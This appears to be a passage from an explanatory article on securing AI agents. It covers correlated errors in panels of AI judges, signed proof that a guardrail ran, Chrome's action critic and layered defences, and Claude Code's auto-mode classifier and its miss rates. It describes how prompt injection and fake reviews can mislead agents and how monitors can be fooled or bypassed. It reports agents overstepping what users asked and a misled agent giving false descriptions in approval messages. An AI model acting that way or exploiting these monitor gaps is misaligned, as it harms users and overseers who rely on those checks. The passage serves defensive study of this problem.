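Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their correlation is zero, and as only one if it is perfect. On the first dataset the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and roughly 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The items were language puzzles, not security decisions, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the judges all read the same text, and a panel of agent reviewers would share that weakness because misleading text in a document would reach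 every reviewer.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A user who talks to somebody else's agent online usually can't tell whether the developer runs the guardrail they advertise. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, offer a way to prove it without making the developer publish the agent. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can produce signed evidence of which program is running inside it. It works as follows:

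1. The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into the protected area, which records the program's hash.
2. The developer adds the private agent, and the public program handles everything that goes in or out of it.
3. For each reply, the protected area signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's message and the reply.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with ones computed from the public program and the conversation.

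The researchers changed the guardrail's code ten times, and the signed document and the reply 100 times each. Verification caught every change. Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, which is tolerable in a chat. The server they used cost about 18 times as much per hour as the ordinary one, though still only $0.19.

The proof is therefore a very hard label to forge, but it covers only a narrow fact. One of the guardrails tested, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of unsafe content, so nearly half could have passed with a valid proof attached. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and adjust the agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

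Even with the proof, the user has to trust AWS, which supplied the protected area, to measure the program correctly and guard the signing key. In the tests, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the program called over the internet. The proof covered only the program, so the user also had to trust the service that produced the verdict.

### A reviewer that doesn't see the web page

Giving a reviewer less information can make it harder to deceive. The planning model in Google's Chrome agent reads web pages, so hostile text on a page can influence its actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the planner proposes. It checks only whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it rejects the action, the planner tries again and, after repeated failures, can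 return control to the user.

The critic receives metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions hidden on a page can't reach it directly. But the planner has read the page, and if the metadata includes anything the planner wrote, a misled planner could pass on a false description, as Claude Code did in its approval messages in Choi and colleagues' tests. Parker doesn't list the fields that the critic receives.

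Parker acknowledges that the critic "has less context" but argues that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job. The missing context matters when a harmful action fits the user's goal. Suppose someone asks for a well-reviewed kettle under $40, and fake reviews lead the planner to a poor one at $35. Adding it to the cart fits the stated goal, and the critic can't see the reviews. Berschadski (August 2026) describes the same design in *Future Mode Part 2* and claims that the critic vetoes an attempted hijacking "instantly". This is plausible when the action is unrelated to the task, but the claim is too strong for cases like the kettle. Neither account gives an error rate.

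Chrome has other layers, which use different information.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Metadata about the action | A bad choice that fits the goal |
| Limits on websites | Which sites the task needs | Harm on a relevant site |
| Injection classifier | The content of each page | Attacks it doesn't recognise, and plain false claims |
| User confirmation | What the screen shows | Anything the user overlooks or can't see |

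The limits on websites reduce the damage if the planner is fooled. A gating function, which also receives no untrusted web content, selects the relevant sites. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, so an agent shopping for kettles would have no access to the user's webmail. The first version tracked only the second list. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data out.

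Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause", which suggests that this step depends partly on a model detecting when a pause is needed. In the kettle example, the shop is a relevant site and the fake reviews may contain no instructions for the classifier to detect. The user's confirmation is then the last chance to stop the purchase, but the payment page probably won't show the reviews that led to it.

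### Giving a narrow reviewer facts it can trust

Claude Code has a similar reviewer, with published error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input because they can carry injections, and removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

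The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent, without checking that those words covered the action. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. A task-bound token avoids this mistake by specifying exactly what the approval covers, but people don't write requests that way.

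Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts but has not restored the text it removed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives data on whether code is going to a public or private repository and whether a command might discard unsaved work. These are also upstream labels, but software collects them, so a stranger's comment can't easily change them. After these and related changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

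The same article shows how weak user confirmation can be. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers did even worse on the 116 commands the classifier let through, stopping six of them, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16.

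Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Chrome's confirmations may work better because they are for less routine steps, such as payments and messages. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, though much of that gap may be because most requests are harmless.
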